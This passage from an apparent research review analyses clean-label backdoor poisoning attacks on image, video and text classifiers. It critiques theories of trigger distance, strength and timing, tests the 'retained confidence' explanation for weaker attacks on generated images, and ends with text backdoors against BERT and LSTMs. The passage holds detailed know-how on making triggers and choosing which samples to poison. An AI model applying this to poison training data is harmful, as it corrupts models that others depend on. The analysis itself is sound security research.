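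### Theories about distance, strength and timing

Other theories of backdoor success leave out the clean model's confidence and look at how the trigger moves images relative to the rest of the data. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, study a constant trigger in a problem with two classes. In their main analysis, the attacker also changes the poisoned examples' labels to the target class. For one simple choice of loss, their result has the form

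C₁(1 − ρ)g − C₂r ≤ error on triggered inputs ≤ (r + C₃h)/ρ

Here ρ is the poisoned share of the whole training set, r is the model's error on new data with the same mixture of clean and poisoned examples, and the C's are constants. The tail probability h is the chance that a clean example lies far from its class average along the trigger's direction. The density g measures how common clean non-target examples are near the place where the trigger moves them.

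If triggered frogs land among ordinary frogs, the model receives conflicting labels for similar images and can't label one group "airplane" and the other "frog" without making errors. The lower bound expresses this. If the trigger moves the frogs to a region with no ordinary images, the model can give that region any label. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best trigger of a given size points in the direction where clean data thin out fastest. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, even an extremely small trigger can work.

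Unlike the bound of Yu and colleagues, this result can predict failure. But the conflict it describes comes from the changed labels. In a clean-label attack, a triggered airplane has the same label as the ordinary airplanes around it, so the model can fit it without learning the trigger. Disruption is supposed to prevent this, so the theory is more relevant to whether a trigger can override a frog's features than to whether the model learns the trigger from airplanes.

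In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about direction. They analyse linear classifiers on high-dimensional data, again with changed labels, and prove for one common loss that the most effective trigger lies along the direction in which the data vary least. Their experiments with a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes agreed with this result. Yang and colleagues' design follows the same principle, but the poor result for their colour pattern shows that the principle can fail when images are correctly labelled.

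The two theories seem to disagree about strength. Wang and colleagues find that a larger trigger makes a more successful attack, while Flynn and colleagues find that the ASR rises and then falls. The difference is that Wang and colleagues use the same trigger in training and testing, while Flynn and colleagues fix the test strength and change only the training strength, s. In their model, the weight that the classifier learns to give the trigger is approximately

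weight = As / (B + Cs²)

where A, B and C are positive constants. The weight peaks when s = √(B/C). With B = 1 and C = 0.25, for example, it is A at a strength of 2 but only 0.47A at a strength of 8. A classifier can fit poisoned examples with a very strong trigger by giving the trigger only a small weight. That small weight then has little effect when the test trigger is weaker.

Yang and colleagues' clean-label results only partly agree. On CIFAR-10, with the test trigger at 10/255, training triggers at 4/255 and 10/255 both gave an ASR of 96%. On ImageNet, with the test trigger at 24/255, raising the training trigger from 12/255 to 16/255 increased the ASR from 89% to 98%. Neither comparison shows the decline that Flynn and colleagues predict, but the training triggers may have been too weak to cause it.

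Timing is the focus of Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They follow a two-layer network through training on images that contain one of K equally common features, plus a trigger on some relabelled examples. The size of a feature or trigger is its norm, the length of the corresponding vector. The network learns the trigger well before the features if

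(trigger norm / feature norm)³ ≫ n / (m · K)

where n is the number of training images and m is the number of poisoned ones. With 1% of the images poisoned and ten features, the right side is 10, so the trigger has to be well over 2.2 times as large as a feature. The cube makes strength especially important. Doubling the trigger's norm cuts the time needed to learn it by a factor of eight, while doubling the number of poisoned images only halves it.

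This is consistent with the idea that a victim model can learn a strong or distinctive trigger before it learns to recognise airplanes. However, Li and Liu prove the result for attacks that change the labels. In a clean-label attack, the correct labels reinforce the airplane's own features, so their formula may not give the right threshold.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, address the clean model's confidence more directly by studying examples near the decision boundary, where the model gives two classes almost equal probability. Few training examples lie there, so the researchers argue that a small number of poisons can move the boundary a long way. In their experiments, with five to ten poisons near the boundary, the model had a more than 95% probability of assigning all the examples in that region to the attacker's class. Their attack, Eminence, has an ASR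 of at least 90% with no more than 0.01% of the training set poisoned, which would be at most five images in CIFAR-10.

Feng and colleagues write that their analysis covers both dirty-label and clean-label attacks, but its central proposition assumes that the attacker gives the boundary examples a new label. Those false labels move the boundary, and a correctly labelled airplane near it doesn't pull it in the same way. The experiments on choosing hard images found that such an airplane can still help a clean-label attacker because the model is unsure of it, but the proposition doesn't establish this. Like Narcissus, Feng and colleagues' trigger moves images towards the centre of the target class, and it isn't meant to make them more ambiguous.

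## The loss of attack success on generated images

The twelve-trigger comparison tested different triggers on the same photographs. Xiang and colleagues instead took the triggers from six existing attacks and added them to photographs in one set of experiments and to generated images in another. Most of the attacks were less successful on generated images, and retained confidence is meant to explain this result.

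### Six attacks on six small datasets

The six datasets were small. Three had 100 photographs per class, drawn at random from CIFAR-10, ten ImageNet classes and the CelebA faces. The other three were Caltech-101, which has pictures of 102 kinds of object, and sets of car and pet photographs. A method based on the image generator Stable Diffusion made four new images from each photograph by adding noise and then removing it, which gives a similar picture with different details.

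In the first set of experiments, the victim model trained only on photographs, and 20% of those in the target class carried the trigger. In the second, it trained on the photographs and the generated images together. Only generated images carried the trigger, but they again made up 20% of the target class. A class with 100 photographs thus had 20 poisoned images before augmentation and 100 afterwards. (The algorithm that Xiang and colleagues print poisons a fifth of the generated images alone, which would make 80.)

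The table gives each attack's average success rate over the six datasets. Refool uses a trigger that looks like a reflection in glass, and Sleeper Agent prepares the model for a visible patch by making faint changes to the training images.

| Attack | Photographs only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch, labels left correct | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| Turner and colleagues' attack | 2.4% | 1.8% |
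| Refool | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Narcissus | 25.3% | 18.3% |
| COMBAT | 22.7% | 7.9% |

A model that guessed at random would average 6.1% on these datasets. The first four attacks were no better than that on photographs, so their results can't show whether generated images make an attack weaker. Only Narcissus and COMBAT had much success to lose, and they didn't succeed on every dataset:

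| Dataset | Random guessing | COMBAT, photographs | COMBAT, with generated | Narcissus, photographs | Narcissus, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10.8% | 8.8% | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 10% | 40.9% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 12.4% |
| CelebA, 8 classes | 12.5% | 44.8% | 17.3% | 73.2% | 75.2% |
| Caltech-101 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 19.5% | 0.3% |
| Cars, 196 classes | 0.5% | 21.4% | 0.9% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
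| Pets, 37 classes | 2.7% | 18.1% | 4.4% | 32.4% | 11.2% |

COMBAT lost most of its success on all four datasets where it had worked. Almost all of the fall in Narcissus's average success comes from Caltech-101 and Pets. On the CelebA faces, where Narcissus was strongest, generated images made no real difference.

The six attacks give 36 pairs of results, one for each attack and dataset. The attack success rate on photographs was at least twice the rate expected from guessing in only ten of these pairs. In nine of those ten, the success rate was lower on generated images, though in one case by only a quarter of a percentage point. This is good evidence of a real loss, but it comes mostly from two attacks.

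Xiang and colleagues give a single figure for each result, so the variation between training runs is unknown, though it appears to have been large. On the CelebA faces, the ordinary accuracy of the clean model and the model poisoned with Refool differed by about 10 points without generated images and 12 points in the opposite direction with them. COMBAT's losses of 14 to 27 points are probably too large and consistent to be due to chance, but small changes such as Narcissus's on ImageNet mean little.

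### COMBAT, an attack that spares the clean model

COMBAT had the largest average loss, and its design fits poorly with the explanation that Xiang and colleagues propose. An attacker has to choose a trigger before the victim model exists, but the best trigger depends on what that model will learn. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training two networks in turns. One generates a faint pattern for each image, and the other is a surrogate that learns from data poisoned with the current patterns, as the victim later will.

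With no further restriction, the first network cheated. It drew adversarial perturbations that made almost any classifier return the target class, whether or not that classifier had trained on poisoned data. Huynh and colleagues therefore added a penalty for patterns that make a clean model misclassify the image. They tested the result on the full CIFAR-10 dataset with half of the target class poisoned, and also ran the triggered test images through clean models:

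| Network | With penalty: victim | With penalty: clean model | Without penalty: victim | Without penalty: clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 variant | 97.7% | 6.6% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 98.7% | 13.7% | 93.9% | 92.5% |
| VGG13 | 97.1% | 4.6% | 93.2% | 79.8% |

Poisoning the data accounted for nearly all of the success when the penalty was used, but added only 1 to 13 percentage points to the success rate without it.

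The penalty favours triggers that leave the clean model's answer correct, for airplanes as much as for frogs. Retained confidence should therefore be high, although Huynh and colleagues didn't measure it. The trigger succeeded on 98% of test images, even though it should have failed according to Xiang and colleagues' explanation. The theorem's other conditions may account for this. Training the patterns against a surrogate that keeps adapting should favour patterns that a poisoned model responds to on any image, which is roughly what the consistency condition requires.

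COMBAT's success rate had already fallen substantially before Xiang and colleagues added any generated images. On the full datasets, Huynh and colleagues reported success rates of 98% for CIFAR-10, 84% for ten ImageNet classes and 99.8% for CelebA. With 100 photographs per class, Xiang and colleagues reported 11%, 41% and 45%. They kept the trigger about as strong, but they had far fewer images and poisoned a smaller share of the target class in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, shrinking the dataset lowered COMBAT's success rate more than adding generated images lowered that of any attack in the comparison.

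### The argument from the error bound

Xiang and colleagues reach their explanation by elimination. The error bound of Yu and colleagues has terms for the victim's fit to its training data, the flexibility of the network, chance in the sampling of the data, the similarity of the triggers (λ), the consistency of the victim's response (τ) and the clean model's retained confidence (ε). Xiang and colleagues set aside the first two terms and argue that the third depends only on the amount of data and poison, and that λ and τ depend only on the trigger. This leaves ε as the only term that can differ between photographs and generated images. They measured ε on two datasets, found it higher on generated images, and concluded that this difference is the root cause of the lower success rates.

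A higher ε only loosens an upper bound on the attack's error, so it could not prove that an attack will fail, even if every step were right. The elimination also has problems.

The term for fit matters here. With ten equal classes and 20% of the target class poisoned, the bound multiplies the victim's average shortfall on its training data by 200 and ε by 2. On the ImageNet images, ε rose by 0.12, and an increase of 0.0012 in the shortfall would loosen the bound just as much. The victim models' shortfalls could easily differ by that amount, because the models trained on different images and one set was five times as large as the other.

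The claim holds for λ when every image gets the same trigger, as in Narcissus. COMBAT generates a new pattern for each image, so λ also depends on the images.

The claim about τ is wrong by definition, because τ is an average over images. In the earlier example of a triggered frog, the victim gave "airplane" a probability of 0.90 and the mismatch was 0.08. If the victim had learned the trigger from smooth generated pictures, it might give "airplane" only 0.50 on a photograph full of grass and shadow, and the mismatch would be 0.48. With ten classes, τ has a weight of 22, so a rise of 0.011 in the average mismatch would matter as much as the whole measured rise in ε.

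Xiang and colleagues base their claim on Yu and colleagues' remark that τ stays small when the trigger acts as a shortcut. But whether a trigger is a shortcut also depends on the images, because the definition applies only if no linear function of the pixel values can separate the poisoned images from the rest before the trigger is added. The small version of CIFAR-10 has 1,000 photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers. When there are fewer images than numbers per image, a linear function can almost always separate any group from the others, with or without a trigger. Strictly speaking, no trigger is then a shortcut, and the proof that shortcuts keep τ small doesn't apply.

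### Training on one kind of image, testing on another

The theorem also assumes that the poisoned training images and the test images come from the same source. After augmentation, all the poisoned images are generated, but the attacker wants to fool the model on photographs. If the test images were generated too, the theorem would bound the attack's error on generated images that contain the trigger, which isn't the error that Xiang and colleagues report.

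Closing that gap would take at least one more term, such as the total variation distance between the two image sources, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the attack failed on 20% of triggered generated images and this distance were 0.3, it could fail on up to 50% of triggered photographs. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) derives a bound of this sort for ordinary accuracy, using generators that learn only from the classifier's training images. The bound rises with the distance between real and generated images and falls as the training set grows.

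Such a term would depend on the images, not on retained confidence. It would be zero when the poisoned images are photographs and positive when they are generated, so it would predict the same loss of success that Xiang and colleagues attribute to ε.

### Comparing retained confidence with attack success

Xiang and colleagues measured retained confidence on the ImageNet classes and on Pets. The table lists these values with the success rates of the two attacks that had some success. It also includes Xiang and colleagues' own attack, which puts its trigger into the generator's internal representation of the image.

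| Dataset and poisoned images | Retained confidence (APS) | COMBAT | Narcissus | Xiang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, photographs | 0.33 | 40.9% | 14.9% | |
| ImageNet, generated | 0.45 | 14.9% | 12.4% | |
| ImageNet, generated with their trigger | 0.38 | | | 72.4% |
| Pets, photographs | 0.29 | 18.1% | 32.4% | |
| Pets, generated | 0.30 | 4.4% | 11.2% | |
| Pets, generated with their trigger | 0.23 | | | 69.1% |

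On both datasets, retained confidence was higher for generated images than for photographs, and the attacks were less successful. On ImageNet, retained confidence rose by 0.12 and COMBAT lost 64% of its success. On Pets, it rose by 0.01 and COMBAT lost 76%. Narcissus lost about a sixth of its success on ImageNet, which could be due to chance, and two thirds on Pets. If the rise in retained confidence caused the losses, ImageNet, where the rise was twelve times as large, should not have had the smaller relative loss for both attacks.

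A change of 0.01 is also too small to rely on, even if each average covered 1,000 images, so only one dataset shows a clear rise.

The meaning of the rise on ImageNet is also uncertain, because Xiang and colleagues don't say which attack they used or how confident the clean model was without the trigger. Models trained on 100 photographs per class often have low confidence in their answers. Huynh and colleagues' clean model for ten ImageNet classes, trained on 13,000 photographs, was right 85% of the time. One trained on 1,000 photographs would do worse, and much of the gap between 0.33 and 1 may be ordinary uncertainty. This is more likely if the trigger was COMBAT's, which is designed to leave a clean model's answers correct. The rise may also come from using a different clean model, one that had also trained on 4,000 generated images and was better at the task.

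The results for Xiang and colleagues' own attack further undermine the ranking. On ImageNet, its retained confidence was 0.38, which is worse for an attacker than the 0.33 of the older attacks on photographs, yet its success rate was 72%, compared with 41% for COMBAT. The measure orders the three conditions correctly only on Pets, where the new attack had the lowest retained confidence and the highest success rate.

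### What the bound gives for these datasets

Neither Xiang and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues put the measured values into the bound. It is easy to do for the ImageNet images, and the result goes against the explanation. Take a 5% risk of an unlucky draw (δ = 0.05) and the same trigger on every image (λ = 1), and suppose that everything else is perfect. The victim fits its training data exactly, the network has no spare flexibility, and τ is zero. Two terms remain:

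2√(ln(2/δ)/n) + 2ε

Here n is the expected number of poisoned images, written Nαη in the full bound. It is 20 before augmentation and 100 afterwards.

| Poisoned images | n | Sampling term | Retained-confidence term | Sum | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, older attacks | 20 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 1.52 | 41% |
| Generated, older attacks | 100 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 15% |
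| Generated, Xiang and colleagues' attack | 100 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 1.14 | 72% |

All three sums are above 1, so they are uninformative, and the omitted terms can only raise them. They are also in the wrong order for the older attacks, because the bound is looser for photographs, where the attack worked better. Having five times as many poisoned images lowers the sampling term by 0.48, twice as much as the higher retained confidence adds.

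Using the known number of poisoned images lowers the first two sums to 1.27 and 1.17, which are still above 1 and in the wrong order. If there were only 80 poisoned images after augmentation, as the printed algorithm implies, the original formula would give 1.33, which is again lower than the value for photographs.

### A trigger inside the generator

Their explanation led Xiang and colleagues to look for a trigger with lower retained confidence. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and turns it into a picture at the end. Their trigger is a fixed change to the latent partway through generation, so it appears as slight differences in what the generator draws rather than as a pattern laid over the finished picture. The attack's success rate averaged 72% across the six datasets and reached 98% on CIFAR-10, where all the older attacks were near or below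 chance.

This looks like strong support for the theory, but nothing in the way they train the trigger asks for low retained confidence. They choose the change that makes a surrogate most likely to assign the resulting images to the target class c:

minimise the sum of L(h(x′), c) over all the original photographs

where h is the surrogate, x′ is the picture generated from photograph x with the trigger, and L is the usual loss. For a frog, this means making the picture look more like an airplane to the surrogate. For an airplane, c is already the correct class, so the same objective makes the surrogate more confident in the right answer. In other words, it pushes retained confidence up, as Narcissus does.

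Retained confidence, at 0.38 and 0.23, was still lower than for the older triggers on generated images. One possible reason is that the same change has to work for all the classes, and nine tenths of the images in a ten-class dataset come from outside the target class. A change that makes frogs look like airplanes may still damage images of real airplanes. The change may also work better on the surrogate than on the clean model used for the measurement, or the images may lose some detail when the generator redraws them. Whatever the reason, low retained confidence is a by-product here, and the pull towards the target class could explain the attack's success equally well.

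A more serious doubt about the 72% is that the trigger may work without poisoning. An objective that pushes every image towards the target class is likely to produce an adversarial perturbation, which needs no poisoned training. When Huynh and colleagues left out their penalty, their trigger had a success rate of 91% on a clean model. Xiang and colleagues' objective has no such penalty, and they report no success rate for a model trained without poison. Their limit on the size of the change may keep the effect on a clean model small, but until someone measures it, the 72% is an upper limit on what the poisoning achieved.

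The latent trigger also avoids a mismatch that handicapped the older attacks. In those attacks, the victim model learned the trigger from generated images but was tested on photographs with the pixel pattern added directly. The latent trigger exists only inside the generator, so triggered test images have to be generated too. The new attack might therefore do better simply because its training and test images match. A fairer comparison would pass the test photographs through the generator before adding an older trigger.

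### Triggers that survive generation

*Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also compares attacks on photographs and generated images, but its results differ. In the attack it studies, the generator itself learns from poisoned images and then reproduces the trigger in the pictures it makes of the target class. The victim model trains on equal numbers of photographs and generated images and is tested on photographs. For CIFAR-10, the table compares this attack with ordinary poisoning of photographs at the same share of the training set. SIG is a pattern of faint stripes.

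| Trigger | Photographs, 5% poisoned | Generated, 5% poisoned | Photographs, 2.5% poisoned | Generated, 2.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 97% | 99.6% | 91% | 76% |
| Turner and colleagues' attack | 67% | 72% | 36% | 14% |
| Narcissus | 99% | 63% | 98% | 59% |
| COMBAT | 98% | 75% | 93% | 64% |

At the higher poison rate, the two simpler triggers worked slightly better when the model learned them from generated images than from photographs. Narcissus lost 36 points and COMBAT lost 23, but both still succeeded most of the time. A model can therefore learn a trigger from generated images and still respond to it in photographs.

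Lu and colleagues attribute the losses to fine detail. Generators tend to produce smooth images and treat faint, intricate patterns partly as noise, so they preserve a broad stripe but weaken a delicate pattern. At the lower rate, only half of the target-class images used to train the generator contained the trigger, and it reproduced the trigger less reliably. This fits the larger losses in those columns for every trigger.

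This can't explain Xiang and colleagues' results, because they added the older triggers to finished pictures, where the generator could no longer blur them. But it shows that the same two attacks can become less successful for a reason unrelated to the clean model's confidence. The setting was also much more favourable to the attacker. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 photographs, so there were thousands of poisoned images instead of a hundred, and the generator had been trained on CIFAR-10 itself. On ten ImageNet classes, even the stripes' success rate fell from 76% to 67%.

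### Other reasons for the loss

Xiang and colleagues changed several things at once when they added generated images, and any of them could have weakened the attacks.

One possible cause of the loss is the amount of clean data. A target class grew from 80 clean photographs to 400 clean images, so the victim could learn more about what the class looks like and rely less on the trigger. However, the number of poisoned images rose in proportion, and attacks can succeed with much more clean data than this. Huynh and colleagues poisoned 25 of the 50,000 images in the full CIFAR-10 dataset, with a somewhat stronger trigger, and COMBAT still had a success rate of 72%. More clean data therefore seems unlikely to be the whole cause. A direct test would be to enlarge the small datasets with real photographs instead of generated ones. ImageNet has enough unused photographs of the same ten classes, and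 any loss that remained would not be caused by image generation.

Generated images also differ from photographs in quality and appearance, a gap that *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) describes as significant. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) notes that such differences can make a classifier worse on real images if developers use generated ones indiscriminately. They may also make a trigger less effective. For example, if Xiang and colleagues trained COMBAT's networks only on photographs, its patterns would be tailored to a victim model unlike the one they attacked.

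The gap can be small. In *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a ResNet-18 trained only on generated CIFAR-10 images classified 91.0% of real test photographs correctly, compared with 92.5% for one trained on real images. This may be why Lu and colleagues' simpler triggers carried over so well on CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues' gap was probably wider, because they used a general-purpose generator and had few photographs to guide it, but they didn't measure it.

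Generators also leave small flaws in their images, and *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) presents a method meant to stop classifiers from learning them. These flaws could hide a trigger from the model. By Yang and colleagues' formula for separability, if flaws double the normal variation along a trigger's direction, the trigger stands out only a quarter as much. But if generated images are unusually smooth, the same trigger will stand out more. Comparing the natural variation of real and generated images along each trigger's direction would show which effect occurs, and it requires no training.

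Attacks may succeed less often on generated images because these images are typical examples of their class. This possibility is the closest to Xiang and colleagues' own explanation. A generator prompted for an airplane tends to produce an obvious one, and Nguyen and colleagues found that poisoning easy images works badly. *Can Synthetic Images Serve as Effective and Efficient Class Prototypes?* (2025) already relies on generated images being typical, using them as the standard examples for classifying real photographs.

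There is little direct evidence that classifiers are more confident about generated images. In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), a network's confidence in its correct answers ranged from 4.9% to 99.9% on real photographs of cats and dogs, and from 4.8% to 99.9% on synthetic ones. These ranges are nearly identical, but the averages could still differ, and the synthetic images were made from 3D models. The generated images in Xiang and colleagues' experiments started from particular photographs, so they may have kept some of the odd angles and cluttered backgrounds that make a photograph hard to classify.

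If attacks succeed less often on generated images because those images are easy to classify, an attacker could avoid the loss by poisoning only the ones that are hard for a clean model to classify. If this restored most of the lost success with the same triggers, it would be good evidence for the theory.

Training on generated images may also make the model more robust. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) tested versions of CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions. The versions trained on synthetic images, alone or mixed with real ones, were more robust than the version trained only on real images. Adding real images to the synthetic ones improved accuracy under adversarial attack and calibration. The gain in robustness from generated images is well established for models trained on adversarial perturbations. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) describe it as substantial in *Expanding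 the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, all the top models on RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarial robustness, use generated data.

Xiang and colleagues used ordinary training, so the effect may be smaller in their classifiers. If it exists, a clean model trained on the enlarged dataset would keep more of its confidence when a trigger appears, even on the original photographs. This change in the model would raise retained confidence whether or not generated images are harder to disturb.

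## Attack success on video, text and other datasets

If retained confidence explains why attacks weaken on generated images, it should also help explain why the same attack works on one set of photographs but fails on another, or on video. Success rates vary widely between datasets, but researchers have rarely measured retained confidence alongside them, and the datasets usually differ in several other ways too.

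### CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet

Yu and colleagues tested their own attack and seven older ones on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of Tiny-ImageNet, limiting every trigger to 16/255. All eight did worse on Tiny-ImageNet, and the table shows six of them. The two-phase attack comes from *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022), which found that earlier clean-label attacks fail on high-resolution images and proposed a trigger tailored to each image.

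| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' combined trigger | 93% | 82% |
| Sleeper Agent | 70% | 4% |
| Two-phase attack | 70% | 8% |
| Refool | 54% | 11% |
| Narcissus | 50% | 2% |
| Turner and colleagues' attack | 22% | 4% |

(Another table in the paper gives CIFAR-10 rates of 61% for Sleeper Agent and 23% for Turner and colleagues' attack.)

Part of the fall comes from counting target-class images as successes, which adds up to 10 points with ten classes but only 1 point with a hundred. If all triggered target-class images stay in their class, Narcissus fooled the model on 44% of the other images in CIFAR-10 and 1% in Tiny-ImageNet. For Turner and colleagues' attack, the figures are 13% and 3%. The fall is therefore real, but much more than the photographs changed:

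| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100 |
| Image size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 |
| Poisoned share of training set | 1% | 0.8% |
| Poisoned share of target class (α) | 10% | 80% |
| Victim network | ResNet-18 | WRN34-10 (larger) |
| Usual surrogate | VGG9 | ResNet-34 |
| Clean model's accuracy | 93% | 62% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the sensitivity explanation. A clean model that classifies only 62% of images correctly probably has much less confidence in the true class, which should make triggers easier to plant. The explanation could still hold if the triggers disturbed Tiny-ImageNet images far less than CIFAR-10 images, but Yu and colleagues measured V_adv only on CIFAR-10.

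The older attacks were also at a disadvantage when their normal triggers exceeded the budget, because Yu and colleagues replaced those triggers with weaker ones that had a similar effect on the internal features of a nine-layer network. These replacements may have worked less well on larger and more varied images.

Zeng and colleagues had reached an 86% attack success rate with Narcissus on the full Tiny-ImageNet by poisoning a tenth of the target class and tripling the trigger's strength at test time. The difference between 86% and 2% on closely related photographs shows how much the attack settings matter.

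### Many classes or few poisoned images?

Having more classes doesn't necessarily weaken an attack. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes. When Yu and colleagues poisoned 300 images in each dataset and used the same victim network, their attack succeeded 86% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 85% on CIFAR-100.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, got a different result with Turner and colleagues' attack. They poisoned 30% of the target class in five datasets, with a trigger patch that covered 1% of the picture:

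| Dataset | Classes | Large frames (224 × 224) | Format | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | No | Photographs | 78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | No | Photographs | 44% |
| VOC2012, 10 classes | 10 | Yes | Photographs | 25% |
| UCF-101, 10 classes | 10 | No | Video | 47% |
| UCF-101 | 101 | Yes | Video | 1% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that sparse datasets (many classes with few examples each), high resolution and video each make the attack harder. But when the poisoned share is held constant, the number of poisoned examples varies with class size. Thirty per cent of a class is 1,500 images in CIFAR-10, 150 in CIFAR-100, about 120 in VOC2012 and about 30 videos in UCF-101. The contrast with Yu and colleagues' result suggests that having many classes makes attacks harder mainly because it leaves fewer target-class images to poison, although the two groups used different attacks.

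The attack did better on the ten video classes than on VOC2012, which had more poisoned examples, so their number can't fully explain the attack's success. The larger pictures in VOC2012 are a likely reason for the difference. Zhao and colleagues also used a different network for video, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

Xiang and colleagues' attack had its lowest success rate, 40%, on a dataset of cars with 196 classes. They attribute this to the large number of classes, and their success rates do fall as the number of classes rises, from 72–98% with eight or ten classes to 69% with 37 and 53% with 102. But the car dataset also has only about 40 training photographs per class, compared with 100 in the smaller datasets, so it too had fewer images to poison.

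They are also the only researchers cited here who report retained confidence for more than one dataset. It was slightly lower for photographs of pets than for those of ten ImageNet classes, so if the explanation is right, attacks should have worked slightly better on pets. Narcissus did, but COMBAT did much worse. Two datasets with such a small difference between them are too little evidence to support or refute the explanation.

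SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits, would be a better test. Like CIFAR-10, it has ten classes of 32 × 32 images, and Yu and colleagues' clean model reached 93% accuracy on both. When they poisoned 1% of the training set, however, their attack succeeded 63% of the time on SVHN and 93% on CIFAR-10. Class count, image size and victim network can't explain that gap. The trigger may disturb digits less than airplanes, and measuring retained confidence would show whether it does. The surrogate was also larger for SVHN, and SVHN's classes contain different numbers of images, so a full test would need to check whether either difference could explain the gap.

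### Video

Zhao and colleagues found that a fixed patch in the corner of every frame was almost useless on the full UCF-101 dataset, a collection of short clips of 101 human actions. They suggest the victim model can easily filter out such a patch as irrelevant.

They made two changes. They replaced the fixed patch with one optimised to make a clean model return the target class for videos of other actions. They also added an adversarial perturbation to the target-class training videos before applying the patch, as Turner and colleagues had done with photographs. One version of the perturbation pushed the model towards a wrong class, and the other pushed it towards giving every class the same probability. The table gives the attack success rates on UCF-101:

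| Patch | No perturbation | Towards a wrong class | Towards equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, changing between frames | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Optimised | 61% | 82% | 77% |

The first row is hard to explain by disruption alone, because the fixed patch failed even though the perturbation should have greatly reduced the clean model's confidence in the correct action. The optimised patch worked 61% of the time without any perturbation. This patch should move videos towards the target class, so the clean model may have stayed confident when the patch appeared on target-class videos.

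The perturbations did help once the patch was effective, adding 16 to 21 points on UCF-101 and about 12 on HMDB-51, a dataset of 51 actions. This agrees with Turner and colleagues' results on photographs. However, some of the optimised patch's success may not depend on poisoning, because Zhao and colleagues designed the patch to fool a clean model.

The attack also failed almost every time when the whole target class was poisoned, but it succeeded more than 60% of the time when the poisoned share was between 20% and 70%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the victim model needs clean videos to learn the target class's normal features, which the patch imitates. Without clean videos, the model may learn some other feature, possibly the perturbation itself, which is absent from the test videos. Narcissus also imitates the target class, so poisoning 80% of the class may have contributed to its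 failure on Tiny-ImageNet.

Preprocessing also had a large effect. Some video models use optical flow, which measures how each part of the picture moves between frames. With 70% of the target class poisoned, the attack's success rate was 69% against a network that received the ordinary frames and 15% against one that received the optical flow. Combining the two networks gave 55%. Zhao and colleagues had optimised the patch for colour values, and converting those values into motion removed much of its effect.

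They report success rates and accuracy, but not the clean model's confidence on target-class videos with the patch and perturbation. The sensitivity explanation is therefore untested on video.

### Text

The perturbation budget used for pixels, such as 16/255, has no equivalent for words, which can't be changed by small numerical amounts. Researchers can instead limit how many words change or require the new text to keep the original meaning. These two limits can rank the same changes differently, because one extra word may reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite may preserve it.

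*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, by Kirci and Gursoy, covers four triggers. One inserts a meaningless short string such as "cf", and another inserts a whole sentence such as "I watched this movie". The other two rewrite the text, one with a particular sentence structure and the other in a biblical style.

An analyst could measure retained confidence on text in the same way as on images. The error bound is harder to adapt because its consistency condition compares a triggered input with the trigger alone, and a trigger such as biblical style can't exist without a text.

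Kirci and Gursoy trained a surrogate model on the clean data and chose which target-class texts to poison based on the probability it gave each text's correct label. Poisoning the texts with the lowest probabilities worked best. They tested this strategy with four triggers, four victim models and three datasets, poisoning 2% of each training set. The average success rate was 68% with the lowest-probability texts and 42% with randomly chosen ones. Choosing texts with probabilities near 50% helped less, with average success rates of 55% for texts just above 50% and 53% for texts just below.

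The 26-point gain is probably somewhat overestimated. In six of the 48 comparisons, the model trained on randomly chosen poisons had a success rate of zero and an accuracy of 86% or 50%, the values expected if it gave every text the same label. One model trained on the hardest texts showed the same pattern. Without these seven comparisons, the average success rates are 49% and 69%, a gain of 21 points. The gain also depended on the victim model and averaged only 3 points for LSTMs, perhaps because the surrogate was a transformer.

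The choice of dataset mattered as much as the choice of texts. SST2 and IMDB both contain film reviews with two labels, positive and negative, but an SST2 text averages 19 words and an IMDB review 234. These are the success rates for BERT, a widely used transformer:

| Trigger | SST2, random texts | SST2, hardest texts | IMDB, random texts | IMDB, hardest texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted string | 93% | 99.5% | 7% | 94% |
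| Inserted sentence | 76% | 74% | 10% | 62% |
| Sentence structure | 36% | 55% | 41% | 95% |
| Biblical style | 28% | 31% | 82% | 99% |

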